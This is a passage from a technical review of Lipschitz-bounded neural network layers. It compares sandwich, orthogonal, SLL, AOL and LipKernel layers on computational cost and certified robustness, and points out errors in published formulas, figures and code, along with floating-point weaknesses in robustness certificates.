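They also call their construction a tight reparameterization, claiming that their weights coincide with all weights that satisfy the LMI, apart from cases of measure zero. The derivation shows that the chosen weights satisfy the constraints, but it fixes $\Lambda_j = I$ as a simple solution and does not prove the converse. For ReLU, this choice excludes some weights but no functions, because rescaling a neuron's input and output can turn any positive multiplier into 1. For the hyperbolic tangent, it also excludes some functions. For example, the network $\tfrac12\tanh(2x)$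 satisfies the LMI with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = \tfrac14$, but $\lambda = 1$ requires $w_0^2 + w_1^2 \le 2$, and here the sum is 4.25. A sandwich layer can represent this function with $\Psi = \tfrac12$.

The excluded cases of measure zero also include familiar layers. For $\mathcal L = 1$, $D_1$ must be positive definite, which means $\|A\| < 1$, so the construction can approach but not reach the full skip connection that every CPL and SLL layer has.

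A more serious problem affects the last block. A skip connection of 0.5 leaves room for slopes between $-1.5$ and $0.5$ in the other branch, so the condition on $B$ can't treat $B$ and $-B$ alike. The printed condition does. Take $\mathcal L = 1$ and one ReLU neuron in each of two inner layers, with

$$A = 0.5,\quad C_1 = 0.866,\quad C_2 = 1,\quad B = 0.75.$$

The printed formulas give $D_1 = 0.75$, $D_2 = 1$ and $D_3 = 0.0625$, all positive. But for positive $x$ and zero biases, the block computes $0.5x + 0.75\cdot0.866x \approx 1.15x$, so its slope exceeds the Lipschitz bound of 1. The formula for $D_3$ squares a sum of two terms but omits the cross term. Including it gives $D_3 \approx -0.80$.

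The feedforward version has $A = 0$, so the missing product is zero and the bound holds. If the released code follows the printed formulas for residual blocks, the certified accuracies that Juston and colleagues report for these blocks are not valid. In their comparison, sandwich networks ranked above both the residual and feedforward versions on certified accuracy.

### The methods side by side

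In the table, "norm" means the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, and the networks have slope-restricted activations.

| Method | Set of networks reached | Skip connection | Main operation per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP training | All feedforward networks that satisfy the LMI (a barrier excludes those with singular $H$) | No | Solving an SDP or factoring $H$, for the whole network at each step |
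| Spectral normalisation | Every norm equal to 1 | No | Estimating the largest singular value |
| Orthogonal layers | Every singular value equal to 1 | No | Matrix inverse, exponential or inverse square root |
| AOL | Some networks with norms of at most 1, including orthogonal ones | No | Row sums of $V^\top V$ |
| CPL | Chains of residual layers with $T = \lVert W\rVert^2 I$ | Yes | Estimating the largest singular value |
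| SLL | Chains of residual layers with $T$ from weighted row sums | Yes | Row sums of $W^\top W$ |
| LDLᵀ, feedforward | Networks that satisfy the LMI strictly with $\Lambda = I$ | No | Cholesky factorization and triangular inverse |
| LDLᵀ, residual | Deep blocks with $\lVert A\rVert < \mathcal L$, but the printed formulas can break the bound | Yes | Cholesky factorization and triangular inverse |
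| Sandwich | All feedforward networks that satisfy the LMI | No | Inverting $I + Z$ |

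## How are sandwich layers applied to images, and what do they cost?

A sandwich layer has to invert the matrix $I+Z$, which has one row per output. Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights (the kernel) at every position in the image. A convolution with 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image has 64 outputs at each of 1,024 pixels, so $I+Z$ would have 65,536 rows. Storing it would take about 17 GB in single precision, and inverting it would take about $10^{14}$ multiplications. Wang and Manchester avoid this by using the Fourier transform to split the large matrix into many small ones.

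### One small matrix per frequency

The idea already works for a signal of two pixels and one channel. In a circular convolution the kernel wraps around the edge, so the last pixel is a neighbour of the first. With kernel weights $a$ and $b$, the convolution multiplies the signal $(u_1, u_2)$ by

$$\begin{bmatrix}a & b\\ b & a\end{bmatrix}.$$

The sum of the two outputs is $(a+b)(u_1+u_2)$ and their difference is $(a-b)(u_1-u_2)$. The sum and the difference are the two frequency components of this signal, and the convolution multiplies each by its own factor without mixing them.

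For an $s \times s$ image, the discrete Fourier transform produces $s^2$ complex numbers per channel, one for each frequency. With $p$ input channels and $q$ output channels, each frequency $(i,j)$ has a vector $\tilde h_{ij}$ of $p$ numbers, and a circular convolution $B$ multiplies it by a $q \times p$ complex matrix $\tilde B_{ij}$. Transposing and inverting a convolution also work one frequency at a time, so we can apply the Cayley transform at each frequency separately. Its formulas stay the same, except that the conjugate transpose, written with a star, replaces each transpose. The result satisfies $\tilde A\tilde A^* + \tilde B\tilde B^* = I$ at every frequency. Since the Fourier transform preserves length up to a constant factor, the two large pixel-space matrices satisfy the same condition, and the layer has Lipschitz bound 1.

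For the two-pixel signal, let $X = 0$ and let $Y$ have the kernel $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Then $Y$ multiplies the sum of the pixels by 1 and their difference by 0, so the single-neuron formulas give $(A, B) = (0, -1)$ for the sum and $(1, 0)$ for the difference.

Only about half of the frequencies need this calculation. The pixels are real numbers, so the matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates of each other. This leaves $s(\lfloor s/2\rfloor + 1)$ frequencies to compute for an $s \times s$ image, which is 544 out of 1,024 for a 32 × 32 image.

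### The layer in six steps

Algorithm 1 in Wang and Manchester's paper computes the output using four trainable quantities: the kernels $X$ and $Y$, a vector $d$ with one entry per output channel, and the bias $b$.

1. Take the Fourier transform of the input image.
2. Set $\Psi = \mathrm{diag}(e^d)$, take the Fourier transform of $X$ and $Y$, and apply the Cayley transform at each frequency to get $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$.
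3. At each frequency, multiply the input vector by $\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}\tilde B$.
4. Transform the result back to pixels, add the bias, apply the activation, and transform to frequencies again.
5. At each frequency, multiply by $\sqrt2\,\tilde A^*\Psi$.
6. Transform the result back to pixels.

Step 4 has to convert back to pixels because an activation mixes frequencies. The two-pixel signal $(1, -1)$ has sum 0, but ReLU turns it into $(1, 0)$, which has sum 1. The proof of the Lipschitz bound also requires each activation slope to act on a single pixel value.

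All the pixels of a channel share one entry of $\Psi$, so the scaling commutes with the Fourier transform and the layer can apply it at each frequency in steps 3 and 5.

Each sandwich convolution uses four Fourier transforms. An orthogonal convolution needs only two, because its activation comes after the return to pixels. If one sandwich convolution directly follows another at the same image size, the last transform of the first and the first transform of the second cancel. A program that skips both needs only two transforms per layer in the middle of such a chain.

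### Counting the inverses

The layer inverts one complex $q \times q$ matrix for each of the $s(\lfloor s/2\rfloor+1)$ frequencies. With 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image, it computes 544 inverses of size 64, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. Inverting a $q \times q$ matrix takes about $q^3$ multiplications, so the 544 inverses take about 143 million complex multiplications, compared with $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ real ones for the undivided matrix. Doubling the channels to 128 multiplies the inversion work by about eight. Doubling the image side to 64 multiplies the number of inverses by about four, to 2,112.

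The small network that Wang and Manchester trained on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) has four convolutions and three fully connected layers.

| Layer | Image side | Number of inverses | Size of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 3 to 32 channels | 32 | 544 | 32 |
| Convolution, 32 to 32 channels, stride 2 | 16 | 144 | 32 |
| Convolution, 32 to 64 channels | 16 | 144 | 64 |
| Convolution, 64 to 64 channels, stride 2 | 8 | 40 | 64 |
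| Fully connected, 4,096 to 512 | – | 1 | 512 |
| Fully connected, 512 to 512 | – | 1 | 512 |
| Output, 512 to 100 | – | 1 | 100 |

The medium and large networks double and quadruple the widths, except for the 3 input channels and the 100 outputs.

The fully connected layers contain over 90% of the 3 million parameters, but matrix inversion takes about as much computation in the convolutional layers as in the fully connected ones, if one complex multiplication counts as four real ones. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much computation these networks need.

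Forming $Y^\top Y$ also takes about $nm^2$ multiplications for a fully connected layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ neurons. In the layer with 4,096 inputs and 512 neurons, that is eight times as many as the inverse takes.

A program computes the Cayley transform once per training step, whatever the batch size, so larger batches require less of this computation per image. The computation for the Fourier transforms and the products in steps 3 and 5 grows with the number of images.

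### Padding, stride and scaling

The Fourier method requires circular padding, so the kernel combines pixels from opposite, unrelated edges of a photograph. Most image networks instead surround the image with zeros. We could add a border of zeros before a sandwich convolution without affecting the bound, since the border doesn't change the distance between two images, but the larger image would have more frequencies.

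A convolution with stride 2 normally moves the kernel two pixels at a time, which halves the image's height and width. Wang and Manchester emulate this by turning each 2 × 2 block into a single pixel with four times as many channels, then applying an unstrided convolution. For example, a 32 × 32 image with 32 channels becomes a 16 × 16 image with 128 channels. Rearranging the entries of a vector preserves its norm, so the layer keeps its Lipschitz bound. The number of inverses falls from 544 to 144, but $Y$ has four times as many input channels.

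All the experiments rescale $X$ and $Y$ by learned scales $g$ and $h$, as described earlier for the Cayley transform. The optimizer is Adam, with a learning rate that rises to a peak of 0.01 and then falls.

The networks in the timing comparison also normalise the input, dividing each colour channel by its standard deviation over the data set. This division increases the differences between images, and Wang and Manchester give a bound of about $4.1\gamma$ for the whole model. A certificate in pixel units must use this larger bound. With $\gamma = 1$, a gap of 0.5 between the top two scores gives a certified radius of about 0.086, compared with 0.354 without normalisation.

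### Seconds per epoch

Wang and Manchester ran all their experiments on an Nvidia A5000, a workstation graphics card, and report the time per epoch (one pass through the training data). The number of parameters is in brackets.

| Layer | CIFAR-100, small | CIFAR-100, medium | CIFAR-100, large | TinyImageNet, small | TinyImageNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 19 s (3M) | 23 s (12M) | 78 s (48M) | 60 s (10M) | 139 s (37M) |
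| Orthogonal | 20 s (3M) | 22 s (12M) | 55 s (48M) | 57 s (11M) | 89 s (43M) |
| AOL | 18 s (3M) | 21 s (12M) | 73 s (48M) | 62 s (11M) | 270 s (43M) |
| SLL | 29 s (41M) | 52 s (78M) | 121 s (118M) | 203 s (165M) | 363 s (314M) |

Training lasted 100 epochs, which took a little over two hours for the large sandwich network on CIFAR-100. The small and medium sandwich networks trained about as fast as the orthogonal ones there, but the large one took 42% longer. On TinyImageNet, which has larger photographs in 200 classes, the medium sandwich network took 56% longer than the orthogonal one. The two additional Fourier transforms and the second matrix product in each convolution probably account for part of the difference, but the paper doesn't break the times down.

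The epoch time with sandwich layers also grows more slowly than the inversion work. That work rises about eightfold from the small network to the medium one and again from medium to large, while the epoch time rose by factors of 1.2 and 3.4. In the small network, other tasks such as loading data and processing the images presumably took most of the time.

SLL networks needed far more parameters than sandwich networks, but not proportionally more training time. On CIFAR-100, the small SLL network has about 14 times as many parameters as the small sandwich network, and an epoch took 1.5 times as long. SLL computes $T$ from row sums and needs no matrix inverse.

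AOL also avoids inverses, but its medium network took 270 seconds on TinyImageNet, compared with 139 for the sandwich network. AOL layers don't support strides, so all four convolutions ran on the full-size image, and an average-pooling step shrank it at the end.

These times are for whole networks with different architectures. Wang and Manchester give no epoch time for an unconstrained network of the same size, so we can't tell from the table how much the guarantee adds to ordinary training time. They also measured accuracy, which determines whether the training time is worthwhile. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) covers memory and speed for a wider range of layers.

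### What a trained network can store

After training, a fully connected sandwich network becomes an ordinary network with weights $W_k$ and no inverses. A convolutional one keeps part of its overhead. A program can compute $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$ once and store them, because they depend only on the trained parameters, but it must compute the Fourier transforms of the image and the activations for every input.

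For 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image, the stored matrices $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$ together contain about 4.5 million complex numbers, or 9 million real numbers. That is about 240 times as many as the 36,864 weights in an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution with the same channels.

We can't recover a small kernel from them, even if $X$ and $Y$ have small kernels, because the inverse of a convolution generally reaches across the whole image. Take a long row of pixels with one channel, $X = 0$ and the two-pixel kernel $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for $Y$. The kernel of $B$ then has the entries

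$$\dots,\; -0.017,\; 0.101,\; -0.586,\; -0.586,\; 0.101,\; -0.017,\;\dots$$

Each further step from the centre of the kernel multiplies the entry by about $-0.17$, so the entries never reach zero. If we cut off the small ones, $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$ no longer holds exactly, and the shortened layer needs a new proof of its Lipschitz bound. Keeping every entry requires a kernel as large as the image, with 1,024 entries per pair of channels instead of 9.

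### Convolutions with ordinary kernels

*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes this overhead by choosing the entries of a small kernel directly, so the trained network uses standard convolutions. It represents a convolution as a system that scans the image and stores the pixels it needs. Each layer then has its own small LMI, linked to those of neighbouring layers by shared matrices, as in the group's earlier method for one-dimensional convolutions. Fully connected layers use Wang and Manchester's construction.

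For a 3 × 3 kernel, the optimizer sets two of the three rows freely. The method computes the third from those two and a Cayley transform so that the layer's inequality holds.

Pauli and colleagues timed single layers of LipKernel, sandwich and orthogonal convolutions on an Intel i7 laptop. They varied the number of channels, image size and kernel size, and averaged over ten random initialisations. LipKernel layers took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds. The sandwich and orthogonal layers took from around 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds, which is two to three orders of magnitude slower. Kernel size made little difference. They say that a robot that has to run its network in every control cycle could complete 100 cycles per second with LipKernel, but only one every ten seconds with the slower layers.

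Random weights are good enough for a timing test, because the number of operations doesn't depend on their values. The size of the gap is less certain. Pauli and colleagues list matrix inverses among the operations a sandwich layer needs at inference, but a program can compute these in advance. With 64 channels in and out, the inverses take about 32 times as many multiplications as applying the stored matrices to one image. If the timings include the inverses, storing $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$ would remove much of the gap. A graphics processor might also narrow it by running the calculations for different frequencies in parallel.

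LipKernel is fast, but its training step is more complicated. Besides the Cayley transform, each layer needs several matrix inverses and Cholesky factorizations to build the matrices in its inequality. For 64 channels and a 3 × 3 kernel, these matrices have at most 192 rows, and their size doesn't depend on the image size. The method has about 74,000 free parameters for 36,864 weights, almost exactly as many as a sandwich convolution with 3 × 3 kernels for $X$ and $Y$.

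LipKernel may exclude some kernels that satisfy the layer's inequality, because it keeps one matrix positive definite with a weighted row-sum condition, like the one in SLL, that is sufficient but not necessary. On MNIST, with a Lipschitz bound of 1, LipKernel networks correctly classified 96.6% of the test images and sandwich networks classified 97.3%. LipKernel handles zero padding, ordinary strides and pooling layers, whereas the sandwich implementation accepts only images whose side length is a power of two.

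### What rounding does to the guarantee

The proofs that a sandwich network has Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes rounding in the program that computes the certificate from rounding in the network itself.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in a certifier by Leino and colleagues, which bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' norms.

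The first flaw was a coding error that affected networks with small weights. Tobler and his co-authors trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which hardly changes the function. The program then computed Lipschitz constants that were far too small and reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Brau and colleagues cite this false figure. At that radius, Tobler and his co-authors found adversarial examples for 8,682 images that the program had certified.

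The second flaw let the program certify any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although the smallest change can break such a tie. The third was a rounding error that made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for tiny weights.

Sandwich networks avoid the first and third problems because the user chooses $\gamma$ instead of estimating it from the weights. Rounding can still leave the columns of $Q$ not exactly orthonormal. If $AA^\top + BB^\top$ differs from the identity by a matrix of norm $e$, the proof from the layer's formula gives a bound of $1 + e$ for that layer instead of 1. With $e = 10^{-5}$ and ten layers, the network's bound rises by about 0.01%, and a certified radius shrinks by the same proportion.

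Rounding while the network runs is harder to handle, because no Lipschitz bound covers it. For example, a program that adds 1,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 1,000,000 would return the input unchanged if it computed with real numbers. In single precision, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so an input of 0.281 comes out as 0.25 and an input of 0.282 as 0.3125. The output changes about 60 times as much as the input, and the ratio would be larger for two inputs closer to the jump on either side.

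Murray tested whether the slack in Lipschitz certificates can absorb such errors, using the certifier that Tobler and his co-authors wrote and formally verified. That certifier computes with exact fractions but assumes that the network does too. For three ordinarily trained networks in single precision, a search found false certificates only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the usual radii, a gradient-based search found none among the test images. In half precision, false certificates appeared at radii from $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$, still well below the 0.141 that papers usually report.

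The result changed when someone could tamper with the weights. Murray added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, the certificate was false, because the search found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. It also found 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), with an added bias of 3 million, and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified images), with a bias of 4 million. The search can miss adversarial images, so the true numbers may be higher.

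A sandwich network would be open to the same manipulation. Its biases are unconstrained and don't appear in the LMI, so a supplier could add large, canceling biases without changing $\gamma$. Anyone certifying a network from an untrusted source would have to check the size of the rounding errors as well as the bound.

Murray's own certifier keeps the Lipschitz constant for real numbers and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the certified radius, so an input needs a larger gap between scores to pass. The theory covers fully connected networks with activations such as ReLU that add no rounding error. A fully connected sandwich network qualifies once training has produced its ordinary weights. But the certifier uses the spectral norms of the weight matrices, so it would have to take $\gamma$ as an input to benefit from the tighter bound. The analysis doesn't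 cover the Fourier transforms in a sandwich convolution, which add rounding errors.

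## How accurate were sandwich networks in the original experiments?

Wang and Manchester tested sandwich networks in 2023 on three sets of small photographs. For CIFAR-10, they report only accuracy under attack, in a plot without exact values. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they report accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate table, certified accuracy. The attacked and certified networks differ in size, Lipschitz bound and final layer, so we can't subtract one accuracy from the other to find how much robustness the certificate misses.

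### Choosing the bound on CIFAR-10

The original experiments on CIFAR-10 used each type of layer with $\gamma = 1$, 10 and 100, and an ordinary convolutional network without any constraint for comparison. Normalising the images raised the Lipschitz bound with respect to pixel values to about $4.1\gamma$, or about 4.1, 41 and 410. Certifying a radius of 36/255 required the top two scores to differ by at least 0.82, 8.2 or 82, respectively. CIFAR-10's three colour channels have similar standard deviations, so a sandwich network with $\gamma = 1$ on normalised images is nearly equivalent to one with $\gamma = 4.1$ on raw images.

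With a suitable Lipschitz bound, the sandwich, orthogonal and SLL networks classified clean images more accurately than the unconstrained network, but too small a bound reduced this accuracy. Under the larger attacks (72/255 and 108/255), the smallest bound gave the best results. AOL was the exception both on clean images and under the larger attacks. Wang and Manchester report an improvement of close to 60% over the unconstrained network at 72/255, apparently meaning percentage points.

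The best bound $\gamma$ depends on the attack size because a loss function rewards gaps between scores only up to a certain size, and a given gap protects a smaller region when $\gamma$ is larger. With $\gamma = 1$, an attack of size 108/255 can shrink a gap by at most about 2.5. With $\gamma = 10$, the limit is about 25, and few images are likely to have a gap larger than that. The larger bound makes it easier for the network to fit clean images, but the guarantee is too weak to matter, so any robustness must have another source.

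Sandwich networks were more accurate than orthogonal and AOL networks in every setting. SLL networks were slightly more accurate than sandwich networks, but they had 41 million parameters, while the sandwich networks had 3 million.

### Learning curves

Wang and Manchester also plotted test error during training, from five runs, with $\gamma = 100$ on CIFAR-10 and $\gamma = 10$ on CIFAR-100. The sandwich network's error fell below the unconstrained network's final error in less than half as many epochs.

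The unconstrained network's test error appeared to fall, rise for a while and then fall again during training, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. The test error of every Lipschitz-bounded network fell steadily. Other researchers had suggested that penalising large weights reduces other forms of double descent, but Wang and Manchester knew of no earlier report of Lipschitz-bounded networks avoiding the epoch-wise form.

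The original experiments did not test what prevented the rise in error. The Lipschitz bounds in these runs were very loose, about 410 in pixel values on CIFAR-10, so the networks had no useful robustness certificates. If the bound did prevent the rise, it did so by limiting extreme sensitivity during training, and it could also help people who care only about clean accuracy.

### Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

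For the two harder data sets, Wang and Manchester trained networks with bounds from 0.5 to 16 and kept the bound with the best accuracy under an attack of size 36/255, which was $\gamma = 2$ on CIFAR-100 and $\gamma = 1$ on TinyImageNet. They trained for 100 epochs and averaged each result over three runs. The table gives results in percent for the largest networks of each type, which are the "large" ones on CIFAR-100 and the "medium" ones on TinyImageNet.

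| Data set | Layer | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich | 57.5 | 48.5 | 40.2 | 32.9 |
| | SLL | 54.8 | 44.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| | Orthogonal | 52.2 | 42.5 | 34.3 | 27.4 |
| | AOL | 31.6 | 26.5 | 22.2 | 18.7 |
| TinyImageNet | Sandwich | 35.0 | 29.9 | 25.3 | 21.4 |
| | SLL | 30.3 | 24.6 | 19.8 | 15.7 |
| | Orthogonal | 30.9 | 26.0 | 21.5 | 17.7 |
| | AOL | 16.8 | 14.6 | 12.7 | 11.0 |

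Sandwich networks came first in every column of the results table, including at the smaller sizes. On CIFAR-100, the small sandwich network, with 3 million parameters, reached 44.3% accuracy at a perturbation size of 36/255, about the same as the SLL network with 118 million parameters.

The comparison with orthogonal layers is the most direct, because those networks have almost the same architecture. On CIFAR-100 the sandwich network led by 5.3 points on clean images and by 6.0, 5.9 and 5.5 points under the three attacks. On TinyImageNet the lead stayed between 3.7 and 4.1 points. Both types lost about the same amount of accuracy to the attacks, so nearly all of the sandwich networks' lead came from their higher accuracy on clean images. This fits the theory, since both types had the same Lipschitz bound and sandwich layers allow a wider set of functions under it.

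As in the square-wave experiment, part of the lead may come from the default ReLU activation, and orthogonal networks with GroupSort might have narrowed the gap.

Wang and Manchester's AOL results look too weak to represent that method. Araujo and colleagues list a large AOL network with a certified accuracy of 33.7% on CIFAR-100 at 36/255. A network's accuracy under attack can't be lower than its certified accuracy, so that network would keep at least 33.7% under attack, whereas the one Wang and Manchester trained kept only 26.5%. Wang and Manchester report a single bound for each data set, although AOL had responded differently to changes in $\gamma$, and the averaging step in their AOL networks may also have lowered accuracy.

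The shared training recipe may also have hurt SLL's results. Its designers trained for 1,000 epochs, with no normalisation and a bound of 1. Their networks had lower clean accuracy than the ones Wang and Manchester trained, but held up better against large attacks. The table compares the two sets of networks on CIFAR-100.

| Network and who trained it | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
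| Sandwich large, Wang and Manchester | 57.5 | 48.5 | 40.2 | 32.9 |
| SLL large, Wang and Manchester | 54.8 | 44.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| SLL large, Araujo and colleagues | 46.4 | 42.1 | 37.1 | 32.6 |
| SLL extra large, Araujo and colleagues | 46.5 | 42.7 | 37.8 | 33.2 |

At a perturbation size of 108/255, the sandwich network led SLL by 5.3 points when both used the shared recipe, but it had almost no lead over the SLL networks from the original SLL paper. At 36/255, the size for which Wang and Manchester chose the Lipschitz bound, the sandwich network was still about 6 points ahead.

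"Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks" doesn't mention separate validation images for choosing $\gamma$. If the test images were used for this, the reported accuracies are slightly too high for all the layer types.

### Last layer normalisation

For the certified results, Wang and Manchester removed the input normalisation, so that the bound applied directly to pixel values. They also replaced the output layer with one that uses last layer normalisation, a technique from Singla, Singla and Feizi's *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021). This technique requires the version of the certificate that Tsuzuku and colleagues used, which depends on the distances between rows of the last weight matrix.

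Let $g(x)$ be the vector that enters the last layer, and suppose that $g$ has Lipschitz bound 1. The last layer has one row of weights $w_i$ for each class, and the program divides each row by its own length, so $\|w_i\| = 1$. The score of class $i$ is $F_i(x) = w_i\cdot g(x) + b_i$. The gap between the predicted class $y$ and a rival $j$ is therefore

$$F_y(x) - F_j(x) = (w_y - w_j)\cdot g(x) + b_y - b_j.$$

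A perturbation $\delta$ moves $g(x)$ by at most $\|\delta\|$, so it changes this gap by at most $\|w_y - w_j\|\,\|\delta\|$. Class $j$ can't overtake class $y$ until the gap reaches zero. The prediction is therefore stable within the radius

$$r(x) = \min_{j\neq y}\frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|}.$$

This proof holds even when the last layer's spectral norm isn't 1, which is often the case. If all 100 rows for CIFAR-100 pointed in almost the same direction, the norm would be close to $\sqrt{100} = 10$, and the usual certificate would divide each gap by about 14. The certificate above divides by the distance between two rows, which is small when the rows are similar.

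Two unit rows at an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. A score gap of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 if the rows are 60° apart, 0.354 if they are perpendicular and 0.25 if they point in opposite directions. The runner-up class therefore doesn't always determine the radius. If its score is 0.5 below the top score and its row is 60° from the top class's row, it allows a radius of 0.5, but a class that is 0.6 below and whose row points in the opposite direction allows only 0.3.

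Singla and colleagues normalised the rows because, without this step, training often produced long rows, which increased the distances and shrank the certificates.

They developed last layer normalisation for data sets with many classes. In an orthogonal last layer for 100 classes, each row has to be perpendicular to the 99 others, so turning one row towards the images of its class forces the others to turn. Normalisation lets each row turn independently. On one of their orthogonal networks, the method raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.80 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 4.71.

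The output layer of a sandwich network is less strict than an orthogonal one, because its matrix $B_L$ only needs a spectral norm of at most 1. This limit still constrains the rows for different classes jointly. For example, if 100 rows of $B_L$ had the same direction and length, that length could be at most 0.1.

### Certified accuracy

Wang and Manchester compared their certified networks only with SLL, and took the SLL figures from Araujo and colleagues' paper. The table shows the figures in percent, as Wang and Manchester printed them.

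| Data set | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich | 26M | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | SLL small | 41M | 44.9 | 34.7 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| | SLL extra large | 236M | 46.5 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 22.7 |
| TinyImageNet | Sandwich | 39M | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| | SLL small | 167M | 26.6 | 19.5 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| | SLL extra large | 1.1B | 32.1 | 23.0 | 16.9 | 12.3 |

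In their abstract, Wang and Manchester claim that sandwich layers outperform previous approaches on both empirical and certified robust accuracy. The TinyImageNet results support this, with a lead of 1.1 to 1.7 points over an SLL network with 28 times as many parameters. On CIFAR-100, the extra-large SLL network was ahead at every radius, and the small SLL network was ahead at 72/255 and 108/255. They describe these results accurately in the body of the paper, where they write that sandwich networks performed similarly to somewhat larger SLL networks and worse than much larger ones. The paper has no certified results for CIFAR-10, and the attack results on that dataset slightly favour SLL.

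Other earlier methods were also close on CIFAR-100. The large AOL network listed by Araujo and colleagues has certified accuracies of 33.7%, 26.3% and 20.7% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The sandwich network was 1.6 points better at the smallest radius, equal at the middle one and 0.4 points worse at the largest, but it beat the large orthogonal network in the same list by 6.1, 7.5 and 9.3 points.

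Differences of a point or less can come from the loss function. Both groups used a cross-entropy loss with an offset. The offset is subtracted from the correct class's score during training, so the network has to achieve a larger gap between that score and the others. They set it to $3\sqrt2/2 \approx 2.12$, which corresponds to a certified radius of 1.5 when the bound is 1. Araujo and colleagues also trained with other offsets. For their extra-large network on CIFAR-100, raising the offset from $\sqrt2$ to $2\sqrt2$ lowered clean accuracy from 48.3% to 46.1% and raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 21.8% to 23.6%. Wang and Manchester report only one offset for sandwich networks, so we don't know how much tuning it would have improved the results.

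The sandwich networks are also shallower. They have six convolutions on CIFAR-100 and eight on TinyImageNet, followed by three fully connected layers and the normalised output layer. The small SLL network has 20 convolutions and 7 fully connected layers, and the extra-large one has 120 and 15. The output layers may differ too, since Araujo and colleagues mention last layer normalisation only for CIFAR-100, whereas the sandwich networks used it on both data sets. If the SLL networks for TinyImageNet did without it, part of the sandwich networks' lead there may come from the output layer.

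Some of the copied figures are wrong. For the extra-large SLL network on CIFAR-100, Wang and Manchester printed 28.4% at 72/255 and 22.7% at 108/255, which are the large network's values. Araujo and colleagues give 29.0% and 23.3%. On TinyImageNet, all three certified values in the extra-large row also come from the large network, and the correct ones are 23.2%, 16.8% and 12.0%. The small network's accuracy at 72/255 should be 14.2%, not 12.2%. These corrections don't change the ranking.

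### An error in the SLL code

The original SLL figures had a more serious problem. In October 2023, Araujo and colleagues published a correction because their code did not guarantee a Lipschitz bound of 1. An SLL layer divides by a trainable positive number $q_i$ for each neuron, and the code added $10^{-6}$ to $q_i$ to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the entries of $T$ too small, so the layer subtracts too much. The effect is negligible if $q_i$ is near 1, but it can be large if $q_i$ is tiny. For one neuron with weight 1 and $q = 10^{-6}$, the correct formula gives $T = 1$ and the layer $x - 2\sigma(x)$, whose slopes are 1 and $-1$. The code gives $T = \tfrac12$ and the layer $x - 4\sigma(x)$, whose slope is $-3$ for positive $x$.

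Araujo and colleagues corrected the layer and retrained the networks. On CIFAR-10, the extra-large network's certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 51.3% to about 47%. The changes on CIFAR-100 were smaller. The table shows the version in which $e^{q_i}$ replaces $q_i$, next to the unchanged sandwich results.

| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
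| SLL small, corrected | 45.8 | 34.8 | 26.5 | 20.2 |
| SLL extra large, corrected | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |

The sandwich network and the small SLL network now differ by at most half a point. The extra-large SLL network still leads by 1.4 to 2.0 points. The correction includes no new results for TinyImageNet, so the SLL figures there still come from the faulty code. The error tended to make SLL's certified accuracy too high, so correcting those figures would probably not reverse the ranking. The attack results remain valid, because they describe how the networks behaved when Araujo and colleagues ran them.

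Certified accuracy rose quickly after these experiments. By October 2023, Hu, Leino and colleagues had reached 50.1% on CIFAR-100 and 37.0% on TinyImageNet at a radius of 36/255, using a residual architecture and extra training images from a generative model (*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*).

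## Do independent comparisons confirm the advantage?

Wang and Manchester trained all the sandwich networks in the previous section themselves. At least two other groups have since tried the layer, with opposite results. One group left it out of a large comparison on images because its gradients vanished during training. The other tested it on 121 tabular data sets, where it beat five other methods, including two of the group's own, at every certified radius.

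### A comparison on images that left the layer out

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau, Buttazzo and Lampert tested seven layers with Lipschitz bound 1. These were AOL, CPL, SLL, the Cayley orthogonal layer and three orthogonal convolutions, SOC, LOT and BCOP. SOC sums the first terms of a matrix exponential, LOT uses a matrix inverse square root, and BCOP builds its kernel from many small orthogonal matrices.

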